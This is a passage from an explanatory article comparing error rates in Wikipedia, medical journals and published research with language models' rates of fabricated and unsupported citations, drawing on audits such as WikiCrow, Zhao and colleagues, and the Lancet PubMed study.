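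Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias, and that reviewers who didn't know the source couldn't have favoured either one. This defends the comparison well but the error totals less well, because a reviewer's mistake inflates the count for whichever encyclopedia it concerns. Nature also said that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points, so many of the errors were presumably real.

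More recent studies check Wikipedia's footnotes much as benchmarks check a model's. For *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), Walden, Ricci and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to split 1,485 biographies into short claims and compare nearly 100,000 of those claims with the pages they cite. The cited pages didn't support about 27 percent of the claims. On a test set of 160 claims, the model's ratings matched those of human graders about as closely as the graders' ratings matched one another.

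The 27 percent of claims counted as unsupported may include some that are true and some that do have a source. Walden and colleagues could use only sources that are free to read online, so a claim could fail because the evidence was in a printed book cited alongside the web page. Citations grouped at the end of a paragraph are also hard to match to individual claims. However, the test accepted partial support, because it counted a claim as unsupported only if its score was zero or lower on a scale from −1 to 1.

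In the WikiCrow study, human experts found a similar rate in Wikipedia's articles about genes. They graded statements without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024, *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*).

| Result | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements assessed | 171 | 169 |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
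| Citation doesn't support the statement | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| The same, as a share of statements with a citation | 13.9% | 28.8% |

Skarlinski and colleagues found that in 16 of Wikipedia's 42 failures, the statement had the wrong citation or one that was too broad, but another source in the article probably supported it. The other 26 were reasoning errors, such as a claim that goes further than its source. If only reasoning errors count, about 18 percent of Wikipedia's cited statements failed, which is close to the rate for medical journals. By the same standard, WikiCrow's rate was about 7 percent.

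Wikipedia's factual accuracy is harder to measure, but its contradictions provide some evidence. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, took 700 random facts from the English edition and had an AI system search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicts. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the 700 (99 percent interval, 1.6 to 5.0). In one conflict they describe, one article dates a French nobleman's title to 1515 and another dates it 23 years earlier.

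Semnani and colleagues call the 3.3 percent a lower bound because the system will have missed some conflicts. It is a lower bound on inconsistent facts, not false ones, because when two statements conflict, the sampled one may be correct. The figure also leaves out false statements that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

In this study's dataset of 955 facts, 34.7 percent are inconsistent, but the researchers had deliberately selected facts that were likely to conflict. Bayer's headline, *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, gives 80 million as a minimum for the whole encyclopedia, but that is the study's central estimate, and the interval starts at 37.6 million.

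Wikipedia's contradictions also affect tests that use it as an answer key. In FEVEROUS, a dataset for testing fact-checking programs, other parts of Wikipedia contradict 7.3 percent of the claims labelled as supported. A program that found the contradicting article could therefore lose points.

### Fabricated references in published papers

The medical reviews can't show how often authors cited works that don't exist, because Jergas and Baethge removed a reference from the total when researchers couldn't find the cited work.

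Audits of reference lists suggest that invalid references were rare. In the AI and security papers that Xu and colleagues audited, an average of 0.89 percent of papers from 2020 to 2024 contained an invalid reference, which works out to very roughly one reference in 4,000. Authors could already use ChatGPT in the last two of those years. In 2025 the share of papers with an invalid reference rose to 1.61 percent.

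The rate of fabricated references was initially even lower in biomedical papers. Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers for a letter to *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The Decoder reports that the rate was flat throughout 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024. This timing fits the delay between writing a paper with a chatbot and publishing it. But CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* says increased activity by paper mills, which sell fake research papers, and changes in which journals the database includes may also have contributed.

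*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. A program looked up each title in two large databases, and a language model then removed entries that weren't academic works. The researchers tried again with corrected titles, searched Google Scholar, and counted the references that still had no match. They didn't try to decide which individual references were fake.

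Some of these were real works that the search had missed. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as a baseline and attribute the later excess to language models. They use a regression, but the basic idea is a subtraction:

- estimated fabrication rate = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

If 0.5 percent of an archive's references had no match in 2022 and 0.9 percent had none in 2025, the estimated fabrication rate for 2025 is the difference, 0.4 percent. Counting every unmatched reference as fake would more than double the estimate, to 0.9 percent.

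| Archive | Contents | Estimated fabrication rate, August 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91 |
| PubMed Central | Journal articles, mostly in medicine and biology | 0.27 |

Altogether, Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in these archives added 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued.

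The subtraction also removes any references that human authors were already inventing, so the result is an increase, not a total. It can't separate the effect of language models from other changes since 2022 either. If the databases had become slower to list new papers, for example, the excess would grow even if nobody invented anything. Language models are still very probably the main cause, because the excess was larger in fields where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44, and individual papers followed the same pattern.

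At the end of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in PubMed Central, or about one in 7,700 of the references checked. That is about a twentieth of the 0.27 percent (one in 370) in the table. The rate is probably lower because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed number, which excluded 23 percent of all references, according to HealthDay. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so most of the fabrications were probably among the excluded references.

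The increase is especially steep at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. For *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe checked all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found 295 with at least one fabricated reference. Of these, 20 were from 2024 (0.28 percent of that year's papers) and 275 were from 2025 (2.59 percent). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, the share was 3.7 percent.

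These shares of papers can't be converted into shares of references, because Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper once they found one fabrication. They also searched mainly for references that mention these conferences or arXiv, so the true shares are probably higher. A fake reference may not have come directly from a chatbot, since an author can copy a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

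The program flagged 2,950 papers, but checking by hand found a fabricated reference in only one in ten. The proportion was similar in computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated. At SIGCSE TS, a large conference in that field, fabricated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

### Why models' own rates are so much higher

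In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented between 19.9 and 91.4 percent of their references. The lowest of these rates is ten times the estimate for SSRN, the highest among the four archives.

Different denominators explain much of the gap. An experiment counts only references that a model wrote, while an audit also counts those an author found without a model. Authors also remove some of the fakes, and many authors use models that can search. Suppose models supply 20 percent of the references in a field, 20 percent of those are fake, and authors catch nine out of ten fakes. The published rate is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.4 percent, which is close to the estimate for arXiv. These inputs are invented, and other combinations would fit just as well.

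Reviewers and moderators catch relatively few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also found that 85.3 percent of those in bioRxiv preprints remained when the preprints were published in journals. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 usable responses, 76.7 percent of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 41.5 percent of authors admitted to pasting in reference records without checking them.

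CIDRAP reports that 91 percent of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fake citations. This looks more like authors accepting a few of a model's suggestions without checking them than like a model writing entire papers.

The rate in published papers therefore depends on the models, how many authors use them, and how carefully those authors check. It can rise even while models improve. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of it levelling off in 2025.

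### Which comparisons are fair

GPT-4 invented 28.6 percent of its references in the test by Chelli and colleagues, and the 2015 review found errors in 25.4 percent of references in medical journals. These similar figures don't show that GPT-4 is about as reliable as a medical author, because the medical authors' sources existed and nobody checked whether GPT-4's real references supported anything.

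A fair comparison between human authors and language models requires the same task, the same definition of an error and equally thorough checking. The WikiCrow study comes closest, because the same experts graded both sets of articles blind. The AI system clearly did better, but its developers ran the study, and the result may not apply to other systems or to articles on subjects other than genes.

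The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o. Its sources failed to support about 30 percent of its medical statements, close to the 27 percent for Wikipedia's biographies and clearly worse than the 14.5 to 20 percent for medical journals. The checks followed similar rules, but researchers checking a journal article can get a source's full text from a library, while an automated check depends on what a program can download. That difference may explain some of the gap between GPT-4o and medical authors, but it can't explain the results of the Wiki Education audit, in which most of the student articles had nearly every cited sentence fail verification.

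The best models in the large closed-book audits invented roughly 10 percent of their references, about 400 times the rate of one in 4,000 for AI and security papers. That gap is too large for any difference in rules to explain. However, those models had to write references from memory, while human authors can look them up. None of these studies asked people to write references from memory, and people would presumably do badly at it too. A model with search is more comparable to an author with a library, and in the physics test ChatGPT Deep Research invented none of its references.
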